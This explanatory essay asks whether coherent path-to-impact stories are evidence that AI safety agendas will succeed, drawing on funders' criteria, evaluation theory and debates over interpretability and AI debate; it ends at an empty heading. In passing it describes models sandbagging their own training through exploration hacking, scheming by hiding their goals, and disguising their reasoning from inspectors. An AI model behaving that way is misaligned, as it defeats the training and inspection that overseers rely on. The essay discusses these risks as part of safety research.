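# Is a coherent path-to-impact story good evidence that an AI safety agenda will work?

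## What a path-to-impact story is, and what it would take for one to be evidence

A safety agenda is a research programme meant to make advanced AI systems safer. Some researchers filter dangerous material out of the text a model trains on, some reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained model, and others work on mathematical theories of what an agent is. Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, sorted about 800 links into dozens of such agendas in its third edition. For nearly every agenda, the reviewers also wrote down how the work is supposed to lead to safer AI.

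A path-to-impact story gives the steps by which research should lead to safer AI. Funders and researchers also call it a theory of change or a theory of impact. Each causal step in the story is a link. In Arb Research's story for data filtering, developers take out the harmful material, so the model never acquires the dangerous capability, and an attacker has a harder time bringing it back than if developers had only patched the finished model. For the everyday work of adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training, Arb instead lists about a dozen assumptions, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that deceiving people without practice is hard for a model.

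People who evaluate aid and public programmes have long distinguished causal links from the assumptions behind them. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines a theory of change as the way an intervention "is expected to achieve or achieves change", and counts the assumptions behind the causal links as part of it, even if nobody has stated them. Mayne's *Théories du changement* (2017) goes further and calls a chain of effects a theory of change only once its author has written down what must happen for each link to hold. Mayne's example is a programme that teaches mothers about healthy food so that their children will eat better. One assumption is that the husband and the mother-in-law let the mother decide what the children eat. If they don't, the programme can fail however good the lessons are, so Mayne treats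 every assumption as a risk. Mayne also found little agreement among evaluators on what a theory of change must contain, so two funders who both ask for a clear one may be asking for different documents.

### Judging before the results

An evaluator is anyone who must judge an agenda before its results are in, such as a funder, a reviewer, an employer or a researcher choosing what to work on. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants 500 words to describe the problem and how they would solve it. Reviewers scored proposals on relevance, feasibility, novelty, the team, and whether the work was "actionable", which required them to "outline pathways for impact". More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions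 in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 101 of them reached the shortlist and 60 received grants. Between those two stages, UK AISI staff helped applicants sharpen their path-to-impact stories, so the final panel read stories that the funder had helped improve.

Similarly, the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* puts a clear path-to-impact story first among the things its grantmakers look for, though they will fund a project with a vaguer case if they think well enough of it. They also weigh track record and what they might learn from the grant. One grantmaker scores each application from -5 to +5, colleagues add their own scores, and the average must pass a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3.

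AI safety funding involves large sums and increasingly quick decisions. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to AI safety and security work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. A grantmaker working at that speed has little to judge by except the people, their record and their path-to-impact story.

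Two qualities of a story are easy to confuse when reading fast. Coherence is how well the links fit together: none contradicts another, and each makes the others more expected. Fluency is how easily a text is read and understood, whatever its truth. Here are two invented sentences from proposals for an AI lie detector:

> We will keep our lie detector out of training so that no model learns to fool it, and we will train every model against the detector until it stops lying.
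>
> Given the dependence of detector validity on non-exposure of the model to detector-derived signal during optimisation, our proposal confines detector use to deployment, with withdrawal of flagged models.

The sentence about training every model against the detector is easy to read, but it contradicts itself. The one about non-exposure is harder to read, though its claims fit together. The detector stays out of training, so it remains reliable, so its warnings are worth acting on. Neither readability nor coherence shows whether the detector can detect lies.

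### A running example: training through debate

One agenda will serve as an example throughout. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, but they cannot do this well once the answers are too hard for people to judge. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, each attacking the weak points in the other's case. A human judge, who knows less than either system, decides who has won. Training rewards the winner, so over many rounds it strengthens whatever habits win debates, and the hope is that honesty is one of them.

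*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works this out for one setting, in which an AI research assistant inside an AI company might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. The one in this paper rests on four claims: that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play; that at that level of play the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; that continued training keeps that fraction small once the system is in use; and that the setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

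Stated more generally, and carried through to its effect on the world, the story has six links:

1. When two AI systems debate before a judge of limited ability, the truthful side wins more often.
2. This still holds when the debaters far exceed the judge.
3. Training on the results of debates makes models more truthful and not merely more persuasive.
4. The truthfulness carries over to tasks that nobody checks.
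5. Developers adopt the method.
6. The method is ready in time, before the systems that need it are in use.

Buhl and colleagues' argument covers much of links 1 to 4. It leaves out adoption and timing because a safety case presupposes a developer who has already chosen the method. Their paper also shows how much a single link can depend on. Link 3, for example, depends on the debaters trying their best arguments during training. A model might instead avoid a winning line of argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. An evaluator who reads only the six links would not learn of this danger.

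To estimate the chance that the whole story comes true, an evaluator needs a conditional probability for each link, which is the probability that the link holds given that the earlier ones do. For link 4, that is the probability that truthfulness carries over to unchecked tasks, given that links 1 to 3 hold. People make opposite errors with such chains. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, as when a detailed story about debate seems more likely than the claim that developers will adopt it. In the multiple-stage fallacy, they underestimate an outcome's probability by splitting it into many steps and multiplying estimates that are too low.

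### What counts as working

Saying that an AI safety agenda will work can mean that the research will reach its technical aim, that somebody will use the result, or that risk will be lower than it would otherwise have been. Evaluators of aid programmes make a similar distinction. In the results chain in INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), activities lead to products and services, these start to bring about change, and that change eventually contributes to the desired impact.

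For debate, the technical aim is a method that produces truthful models, which requires links 1 to 4. Getting developers to use the method also requires link 5. Reducing risk requires all six links and a comparison with what would have happened without debate, which the list doesn't include. If every developer adopted debate and it did all that its inventors hoped, but the same developers would otherwise have adopted another method just as good, the agenda would have met its technical aim and been used without reducing risk.

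In practice, one of these outcomes can occur without another. Irving now leads Resolution, a non-profit that pursues debate among other research bets. Its launch statement said that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning is done at the largest scale, which is a claim about the theory's use rather than its quality. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives two purposes for the money: to speed up progress, or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Finding such an obstacle would mean that a technical aim had failed, but it could still lower risk if developers slowed down because of it.

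An agenda can also be worth funding without being likely to work. Resolution describes its projects as bets "all of which could fail", and hopes at least one succeeds. The ARM Fund likewise accepts a high risk of failure when success would be valuable enough. So an evaluator may reasonably fund an agenda while thinking its story is improbable, and a large grant is not a sign that the funder believed every step in the story.

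### When a story is evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose that, among many finished agendas, 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures began with a coherent story. The ratio is then 3, so a coherent story is evidence that an agenda will work. If 90% of the failures had also begun with one, the ratio would be 1, and a coherent story would give an evaluator no information about whether the agenda will work. If the ratio were below 1, a coherent story would be evidence that the agenda will fail.

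So successes alone cannot show how strong the evidence from a story is. An evaluator who remembers that the great research programmes all had a clear rationale has only half of the ratio, and still needs to know what the founders of failed programmes wrote at the start. It also matters how hard it is to write a coherent story for an agenda that is going to fail. The reviewers at Arb Research, who say they are specialists in almost none of the agendas they cover, spent about two hours on each entry, and nearly every entry has a story. The mere existence of a story must therefore have a ratio close to 1. Any information stories carry has to come from the differences between them, such as whether the links support one another or whether the author has made the assumptions explicit.

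A story's fluency and its coherence may have different likelihood ratios, so an evaluator who mistakes one for the other can give the story the wrong weight. The ratio also depends on what "work" means. A tight technical argument for debate might be good evidence that links 1 to 4 will hold but almost no evidence about what AI companies will choose to do in a hurry.

An evaluator starts from the base rate, the share of comparable past cases that succeeded, and the likelihood ratio determines how far to move from it. If half of comparable agendas have succeeded, a mildly encouraging story can leave an evaluator fairly confident of success, but if only one in fifty has, the same story still leaves failure much more likely than success.

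It is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. The set of cases with which an evaluator compares a new one is its reference class, and debate could belong to several: proposals for aligning AI, ideas from theoretical computer science that engineers later used, or safety methods that companies had to be persuaded to adopt. Each would give a different base rate. If success means a fall in risk, the problem is worse, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so evaluators can't simply count the successes. Funders admit some of this uncertainty. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a contribution of about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

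People who think about research funding hold three views on path-to-impact stories. Some consider a coherent story real evidence, because describing an agenda link by link tends to expose its flaws. *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (2020), a working paper on development programmes, presents a detailed kind of story as an aid to predicting success. Sceptics reply that a coherent story gives an evaluator little information, since a capable writer can produce one for almost any agenda, good or bad. A third group thinks that asking for a story is the wrong test of research, because the people who do the most valuable work often cannot know beforehand where it will lead.

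## The view that a coherent story is real evidence

People who treat a coherent story as evidence may be making a strong claim or a modest one. The strong claim is that agendas with better stories are more likely to succeed, so ranking agendas by their stories also roughly ranks them by their prospects. The modest claim is only that the lack of a story counts against an agenda. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the modest claim. It tells researchers to write down at least one concrete scenario in which their daily work leads to the outcome they want. It accepts that events are unlikely to follow that scenario exactly, but calls it "a very bad sign" if researchers can't imagine one at all.

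The modest claim can be true even when the strong one is nearly false. EA Funds, which launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, told donors that most of its grants would return little or nothing, so suppose one agenda in five succeeds. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that 98% of the successes and 90% of the failures began with a coherent story. An agenda with a story would then have a 21% chance of success, barely above the base rate. An agenda without one would have a chance of about 5%, because the likelihood ratio for a missing story is 2% divided by 10%, or 0.2. An evaluator should therefore be very wary of agendas without a story, but having one should barely raise the evaluator's confidence. The strong claim also requires that, among agendas with stories, those with better stories succeed more often.

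### From social programmes to AI safety

In the 1990s American foundations funded programmes to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs in poor neighbourhoods all at once. Evaluators could measure whether unemployment had fallen in a neighbourhood, but struggled to tell whether the programme was the reason. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators write out the theory behind each programme in as much detail as possible, then collect data on every step to find where the theory broke down. Sharon Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, says the article became a classic.

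Weiss's main example is a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme assumes that they lack skills and work habits, and will find jobs if taught both. Weiss broke this into fifteen small steps. These include that the young people hear about the training, sign up and keep attending; that the trainers teach skills employers want; that jobs exist nearby; that employers hire the trainees; and that the trainees stay. Each step is reasonable and leads naturally to the next. Even so, the best such programmes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. In one San Diego programme that policymakers celebrated, about 6 percent more participants than control group members were in work after two years, and part of that difference had faded by the fifth year.

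The founding example of theory-based evaluation had a coherent story but disappointing results. Weiss believed that better theories would make programmes more likely to succeed, but wanted evaluators to draw those theories from social science and test them. In a 1997 article quoted in *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, Weiss complained that many theories then in use were "elementary, simplistic, partial, or even outright wrong". Rogers (2007) found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that the practice had become common and that evaluators often used it simplistically.

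In AI safety, Neel Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, did something similar for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 explanations he had heard for how this work would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some are short: a developer checks a finished model for signs of deception and releases it only if it passes. Others depend on politics, such as regulators demanding these checks because the tools for them now exist. A small discussion group scored each explanation out of ten. They gave the highest score to the idea that seeing why a model went wrong would speed up all other alignment research. Checking a finished model was the most controversial of the high scorers. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023)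 began as an attack on the list.

Looking back, Nanda thought it more valuable to keep several stories in mind than to work backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". Weiss had similarly advised evaluators to follow several possible routes until the evidence rules some out, since a counselling programme might help a young woman through insight, the counsellor's example or practical tips about jobs. This is a problem for the strong claim, because an agenda with five loosely sketched routes to impact may have better prospects than one with a single, tightly argued route, even though the second agenda's story is more coherent.

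### What funders ask applicants to explain

The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences (2026) asks in its call for research on trustworthy AI whether there is "a plausible argument" that a successful project would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems. It lists as a common reason for proposals failing that they do not state clearly what would happen if the project succeeded and what the team would learn if it failed. This is close to the modest claim, since applicants have to meet a minimum standard.

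Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, explained more of the path to impact on applicants' behalf. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research, listed 21 research areas and described the dangers that had guided the choice. Applicants might have to connect their proposals to those dangers. Anyone proposing an entirely new agenda for aligning superintelligent systems also had to explain how it would avoid or mitigate scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals until it can act on them. For a project in one of the 21 areas, the funder had already written much of the story, so a coherent account of it would reveal little about the applicant.

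Longview, which advises donors, requires each grantee of its public Emerging Challenges Fund to have a "compelling, transparent, and public case" for its impact that appeals to a wide range of donors. The fund had 2,171 donors in 2025. Longview uses its private funds for more ambitious, riskier or confidential projects. The requirement is therefore partly about what a fund can show its donors, and a project with excellent prospects could fail to meet it. Other funders, such as the AI company Thinking Machines, don't ask for a story at all. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists the criteria for proposals as relevance, feasibility, the validity of their measurements, and how simple and general the method is.

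The closest counterpart to the strong claim is in how researchers are trained. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had its fellows write research plans. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) gave 40 of the 100 points to the path-to-impact story, and graders checked, among other things, whether the fellow had presented it "in a logical and coherent manner".

### Critics can attack a written story

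The simplest argument for stories is that they expose hidden assumptions. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* describes someone who tests an AI company's models for biological risks. In the story, a test reveals a danger, managers learn of it, and the company holds the model back or adds protections. Writing down these steps shows that the story depends almost entirely on whether the company would slow down because of a bad result, so someone who doubts that it would has little reason to take the job.

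Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave Nanda's longlist this kind of scrutiny in a comment, arguing that checking a finished model "does not have a great story for wins". If the model is safe, the check changes nothing. If it is dangerous, its developer holds it back and a less careful developer releases something just as bad. The check could still gain time, but only if people had been uncertain about the danger, the findings convinced most of them, and the extra time made the difference. Shah preferred to use interpretability tools during training, where fewer things had to go right. A year later, Shah added that the comment had understated the value of checking, because rivals who know that a developer examines its models deeply have less reason to race against it. The discussion had revealed a weak step in the original entry and a route to impact that the entry lacked.

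But in this case the evidence came from the criticism. A story that nobody has criticized doesn't provide such evidence, and a writer can avoid criticism by keeping the story vague. Weiss feared that statements of theory would be "too general and loosely constructed" to test, and noted that shrewd community leaders may prefer to keep their assumptions to themselves.

Defenders can reply that writing a story improves an agenda even before a critic sees it. Some programme developers told Weiss that spelling out their theory had helped their thinking as much as the evaluation itself did, and Weiss thought that over time it made programmes more focused. If so, a good story is partly a cause of success. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) offers some support. It reviewed six published evaluations and found that theory-based evaluation had identified unnecessary parts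 of a programme in at least one case. However, that benefit came from checking the theory against data, so it gives an evaluator little reason to reward an agenda whose proponents have only written their theory down.

### Some agendas have no story that survives questions

A story can set an agenda apart only if some agendas lack one, and defenders can cite testimony that some do. Weiss found that practitioners usually had not thought through the assumptions behind their own programmes. The curator who featured Nanda's longlist had long felt that interpretability must help somehow, but had "a surprisingly hard time" spelling out how. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* says that when researchers ask how their work leads to a better future, the honest answer is sometimes that it doesn't.

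The evidence against this view is that stories are easy to produce. Nanda wrote up 19 of them in one to three hours, though after hearing them from other people. At MATS, former fellows graded the research plans of the winter 2023–24 cohort, and the median score was 76 out of 100. The LessWrong essay contains a story for talking to one's friends about extinction risk. Avoiding superintelligent AI requires international coordination, coordination requires politicians, politicians listen to the public, and friends are members of the public. Its author calls this "an entirely sound story" but adds that soundness does not make it the best thing to do. If this story passes a test for coherence, many others will too.

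Defenders can fairly say that questioning a story helps separate weak ones from strong ones. Almost nothing is left of the story about friends once someone asks how many politicians one conversation will influence, while a story about cheaper ways to monitor AI systems may still be plausible when someone asks who would use them. MATS fellows had also passed a selection process and had mentors to consult, so their scores are weak evidence about applicants in general. Still, nobody in these examples counted how many agendas fail. Schmidt Sciences calls unclear outcomes a common weakness but gives no figure.

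### A story shows what its author understands

Someone who understands a problem can usually say which assumption is most likely to fail, an assumption that others often leave out. Funders look for this kind of knowledge. UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) asks for a problem statement "demonstrating a clear understanding of the challenges", and MATS gave credit for naming key uncertainties and ways the project could fail. For training through debate, an applicant who raises the danger of exploration hacking has shown more understanding than one who only lists the six links.

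Understanding may also affect which questions researchers choose. Orthogonal, an organisation working on mathematical theories of agents, starts from an "at least remotely plausible" account of how the world avoids disaster and works backwards. Its researchers hope this will keep them from puzzling over the wrong concepts, such as what GPT-4 wants. But according to *How theory can help AI safety*, researchers in the same field mostly do not use such stories to steer their research, though it is crucial that they have some that run all the way to application.

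An author's understanding is hard to separate from writing skill and outside help. UK AISI, for instance, helped with shortlisted proposals for four weeks. MATS designed its research plan to resemble an ideal grant application, partly so that fellows would learn to explain their work "in a way that appeals to funders". MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compared the plans' scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows. The correlations with later publications were between -0.04 and 0.08.

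These numbers do not refute the argument. The scores cover whole research plans, and a mentor's rating or a publication is a poor measure of whether research reduces risk. The analysis also raises the possibility that graders and mentors were judging different things. Because the fellows all passed a demanding selection, real differences in their understanding might be too small to detect. But the result does weaken the strong claim for people of roughly similar ability, and an evaluator who already knows the researchers well probably learns little more about them from a polished story.

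### When results come too late

The best argument for relying on stories is that better evidence is scarce. Developers can't learn whether a method aligns superintelligent AI until such a system exists, and a failure then could be catastrophic. Success on current models may not show that a method will keep working. Open Philanthropy expects many current techniques to break down as capabilities grow, because they depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people completely. An evaluator therefore has to reason about why a method works and whether that reason will still hold for later systems.

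Such reasoning can be very strong. Weiss points out that people who evaluate programmes to help smokers quit measure only how many quit, rather than waiting decades to count cases of disease, because medical researchers have already established that quitting reduces disease. *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of chaos theory, whose theorems, combined with observations of the weather, strongly justify not trying to forecast it a month ahead. Both inferences are good because researchers had established the mechanism independently. Many AI safety stories lack such support for their later links, and a lack of other evidence does not make a weak argument stronger.

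Nanda's own field has moved towards getting more feedback. Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for testing the research on tasks that researchers can measure today and that connect to concrete safety goals. The team calls such feedback "crucial" but still recommends starting focused projects from a path-to-impact story. The story gives researchers a reason to think that success on a measurable task bears on the final aim, and without such a reason the task would not be informative about that aim. With debate, for example, researchers can test now whether the truthful side wins before a weak judge. They can only argue from the mechanism that it would still win when the debaters far exceed any human judge, with help from any trend they find as the gap between debater and judge widens.

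## The view that a coherent story tells an evaluator little

Sceptics argue that coherent stories are too easy to write to provide much evidence that an agenda will work. They can still agree that people who judge AI safety research often have little other evidence to use.

### Choosing the work first and the story later

Researchers often pick a topic before they work out how it will help. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety courses and wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023, describes wondering how to reuse a background in mathematics and machine learning, and starting on interpretability "without asking too many questions". *Impact stories for model internals* came out of a session at a workshop for AI researchers that same summer. Many attendees were already excited about studying the insides of models, and the session was meant to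 help them think through what they were aiming for and why.

Segerie also found that 14 of the 16 final projects on one training programme were about interpretability. Someone who had run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that participants drifted towards interpretability because they had spent so much time around people doing interesting work in it. This is a fair defence of the programme, but it also supports the sceptics, because it means participants were influenced by their company and skills when they chose their projects.

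A story written afterwards can still be true, but its author may have tried many routes to impact and kept the one that sounded best. As an invented example, suppose any given route has a 50% chance of looking coherent if the agenda will work and a 10% chance if it won't. If the author considers only one route and it looks coherent, the likelihood ratio is 5. If the author can try twenty independent routes, the chance of finding at least one coherent route is nearly 100% if the agenda will work and 88% if it won't, so the ratio drops to about 1.1. An evaluator who sees only the finished story usually can't tell how many routes the author tried.

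Advocates can even write coherent stories for opposite plans. In the discussion around *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda wanted to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only on the finished model, because training against a tool might break it, and a model that gets no feedback on how its reasoning looks to inspectors may not know how to disguise it. Others wanted to use the tools in training because they thought a skilled deceiver might well pass a final inspection, but training could steer a model away from crude deception before it became skilled. Nanda compared the model to a person whose mind is being inspected by sophisticated aliens, while a commenter thought the inspectors would be more like five-year-olds. Both plans are coherent, and choosing between them requires knowing how well real models can hide things from real tools.

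A story is much harder to fake if it predicts surprising results. Segerie complained that interpretability researchers mostly explained phenomena that others had already discovered. Anyone can fit an explanation to a known result, but a researcher who predicts a surprising one in advance risks being wrong, and someone with an empty story would rather avoid that risk. In the debate agenda, link 1 carries this risk because an experiment could contradict it next month, whereas anyone can write that developers will adopt the method.

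### Nineteen reasons to do one thing

If interpretability were clearly the best way to achieve some goal, its supporters would need only that one reason. A list of nineteen reasons can suggest that they chose the research first and then looked for goals it could serve. Segerie's main complaint was that, whatever the goal, "it is probably better to do it without it".

Segerie argued that developers could look for deception by testing a model's behaviour, attacking it with difficult prompts or reading the reasoning it writes out. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, Segerie expected that it would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting. Nanda had also hoped that interpretability would help predict future systems, and gave the example of models suddenly learning to continue repeated patterns during training. Segerie replied that researchers could see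 that jump by measuring performance, and that interpretability only showed which components appeared at the same time. Segerie also thought that working on governance and talking to experts would do more than interpretability to help rival developers trust one another.

Segerie also objected that a researcher who pursues many goals at once will serve each of them badly, and that a list of benefits leaves out the downsides. Interpretability could, on Segerie's account, help companies build more capable models or give people a false sense that they understand the ones they have. One popular plan is to list every feature a model represents and look for dangerous ones. Segerie pointed out that a feature which responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

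The replies mostly defended particular routes to impact. Segerie had quoted Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability tools. Hubinger replied that the other methods were harder still, since a deceptive model need not write out its deception in any readable form. Shah suggested that a tool that shows what a model is internally "thinking about" could be used in debate, where each debater could criticise the other's hidden reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah was unsure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Shah also pointed out that some of the objections would count against any technique for building aligned models, since any such technique might help capabilities or teach a model to fool its overseers.

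Ryan Greenblatt conceded more. He thought mechanistic interpretability had produced very poor explanations, even though researchers had picked favourable cases, but that coarser methods had a clearer path to being useful because they did not require such ambitious success. Richard Ngo rejected judging novel research by its foreseeable uses at all.

In a later review of the post, Segerie still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical methods at a practical goal outside toy problems. But Segerie largely withdrew the claim that publishing interpretability research was too dangerous, and regretted dismissing the value of understanding for its own sake. These changes came from evidence and argument about specific routes. The length of Nanda's list was a reason to look closely at each entry, but it could not show which ones would fail.

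### When several routes help

A piece of research that is second best for each of ten goals may be more valuable than a method that is excellent for only one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares doing without scientific theories in AI to epidemiologists doing without genetics. Genetics does serve many purposes, because the same knowledge applies to all of them. But scientists could point to those uses once genetics had worked, which is much stronger evidence than expecting them beforehand.

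Having several routes also protects an agenda against failure, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If ten routes each have a 10% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Suppose instead that all ten need researchers to reach a good understanding of large models, which has a 20% chance, and that each route then has a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%, because all ten fail if researchers don't reach that understanding.

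Nanda's list looks closer to the second case. Nanda admitted that some entries overlap and that a more careful list would be much shorter. Segerie accepted the group's favourite entry, that interpretability would speed up all other alignment research, but thought it depended on other entries succeeding, and Segerie rejected nearly all of those.

A few routes do add real protection. Nanda included a weaker form of inspection, which looks only for signs of deception, in case interpretability turns out harder than hoped. Another entry is that once the field expects to understand its models, people will notice how little they understand now. That could happen even if the research mostly failed. An evaluator can therefore ask which routes on a long list would still work if the research missed its central technical aim.

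### Clarity can end an inquiry too soon

A story can also mislead an evaluator who intends to check it. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a rough signal for when to stop. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher Nguyen (2021) proposes that they often use the feeling of clarity. They keep thinking about a matter until it seems clear, then move on. This is usually sensible, because clarity often comes with understanding. But anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

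Someone who understands a subject can easily see connections, sort new cases and explain things to others. A false system of ideas can offer the same ease. Its inventor has an advantage over an honest researcher, who has to include the details that don't fit. The system only has to satisfy people early enough that they never begin a thorough investigation.

No one has to intend this. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered students' test scores into a database as evidence that a class taught skills such as critical thinking. The software then counted the scores towards the department's goals and the university's core values, which included community and engagement. Nguyen could see exactly how each level supported the next and had a satisfying sense of understanding the whole system. It looked much like a path-to-impact story. Administrators had defined the links between levels,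 so the links held whether or not a multiple-choice test had anything to do with community.

Nguyen adds that people who use an institution's standard terms seem clearer, and so more credible, than people whose ideas don't fit those terms. Funders who ask every applicant for a path-to-impact story may create the same effect. If so, an applicant who knows the expected vocabulary will face fewer questions than one with an unfamiliar idea, even if the unfamiliar idea is better.

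Nguyen presents all this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Experiments on fluency support only a small part of it, since clarity involves more than ease of reading. The danger should also be greater in subjects where mistakes are harder to notice. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall down, but people can hold a bad theory of a complex social question for years without learning that it is wrong.

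Nguyen recommends investigating further when an idea feels too easy to accept. Evaluators can do this without marking down clear stories. True accounts often feel clear too, so penalising clarity would hurt the applicants who understood their subject best. Evaluators also cannot simply stop using clarity as a shortcut, because, as Nguyen argues in later work, limited beings have no perfectly secure way to reason. But they can spend some of their checking time on the link that seemed too obvious to question.

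### One bad link can ruin the estimate

Even an evaluator who checks every link may get one badly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why this matters in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a causal model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of any uncertain one.

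Karnofsky imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other doubts. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still wins because the initial guess about the value of colonising space was so large. The cluster thinker counts that calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour and chooses the vaccines, which have better evidence, a stronger organisation and a better record behind them.

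A single error can also undermine a long chain of claims. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing a person's body in the hope of reviving them later, rests on ten propositions, and Hanson gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of one were 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a condition that unlikely, the overall estimate would be far too high even if the other estimates were accurate.

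The same can happen with debate. If an evaluator gives each of the six links a 70% chance, given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of about 12%. Suppose that models tend to avoid their best arguments during training, so that link 3 has only a 1% chance. The true figure is then below 0.2%, but the story would read just as well, because a false link can still be consistent with the others.

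Karnofsky does trust some long chains of logic. Engineers rely on them when they understand every step and its uncertainties, and someone who has investigated the steps so thoroughly that little is left to learn soon also deserves more confidence. He at first dismissed several arguments as naive chains of logic, including those about the most worrying global catastrophic risks, but later found that their proponents had researched them far more carefully than it had seemed. An evaluator who sees only a short proposal could easily make the same mistake.

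Cluster thinking also relies on patterns from familiar cases, which is a weakness in AI safety because there may be no good patterns for AI systems far more capable than their overseers. Karnofsky says in the GiveWell essay that deep understanding, which often requires sequence thinking, allows good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions and produces unusual ideas, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between options. An evaluator of debate could use the six links to decide what to investigate, then weigh the story alongside early experiments, the team's record and the views of informed critics. Applicants would gain little from showing such an evaluator that their argument has no visible flaw, and more from reducing the uncertainty about its weakest link.

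## The view that asking for a story is the wrong test of research

Other researchers argue that basic research pays off in ways nobody could have predicted, so evaluators who ask for a path-to-impact story will reject good work or push researchers to make one up.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to judging research by its path-to-impact story in a comment on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Ngo called this "very much the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research", and asked readers to imagine listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo defending astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it.

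Galileo is an awkward example because he did have a practical use in mind. He spent years trying to sell Spain and the Dutch a method of finding longitude at sea from the moons of Jupiter, but sailors never managed to use it. A funder who asked him for a path-to-impact story would have heard a coherent one, but learned almost nothing from it about what astronomy would eventually make possible.

Part of Ngo's complaint was that alignment researchers spend too much effort working backwards from the outcome they want, and too little working forwards from questions where they can get useful feedback. He thought most machine learning researchers make the opposite mistake. He also agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

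### How researchers defend the view

Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for the research organisation FAR.AI asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's strategy. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a "handful" of them disagreed with the project's aim because they thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact. Four said that anything that improves society's understanding of the problem is reliably helpful. The interviewer chose people partly because they were senior and easy to reach, so these numbers are evidence only that some experienced researchers hold the view.

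When the interviewer asked Ngo, one of the 17, for a theory of change for doing good science, he replied, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to". He considered it almost axiomatic that understanding things helps, and described the history of science as one of failed plans and accidental discoveries. The sceptics could quote the same reply as evidence that stories are easy to produce.

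Working backwards also requires a forecast of what advanced AI will look like. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Language models took over instead. Evan Hubinger defended the very theoretical work of earlier years, saying that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but by the time of the interview he thought the best work was all empirical. A researcher who had planned a route to safety around AlphaGo-like systems would have had to redo much of the plan.

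### Where health research money ended up

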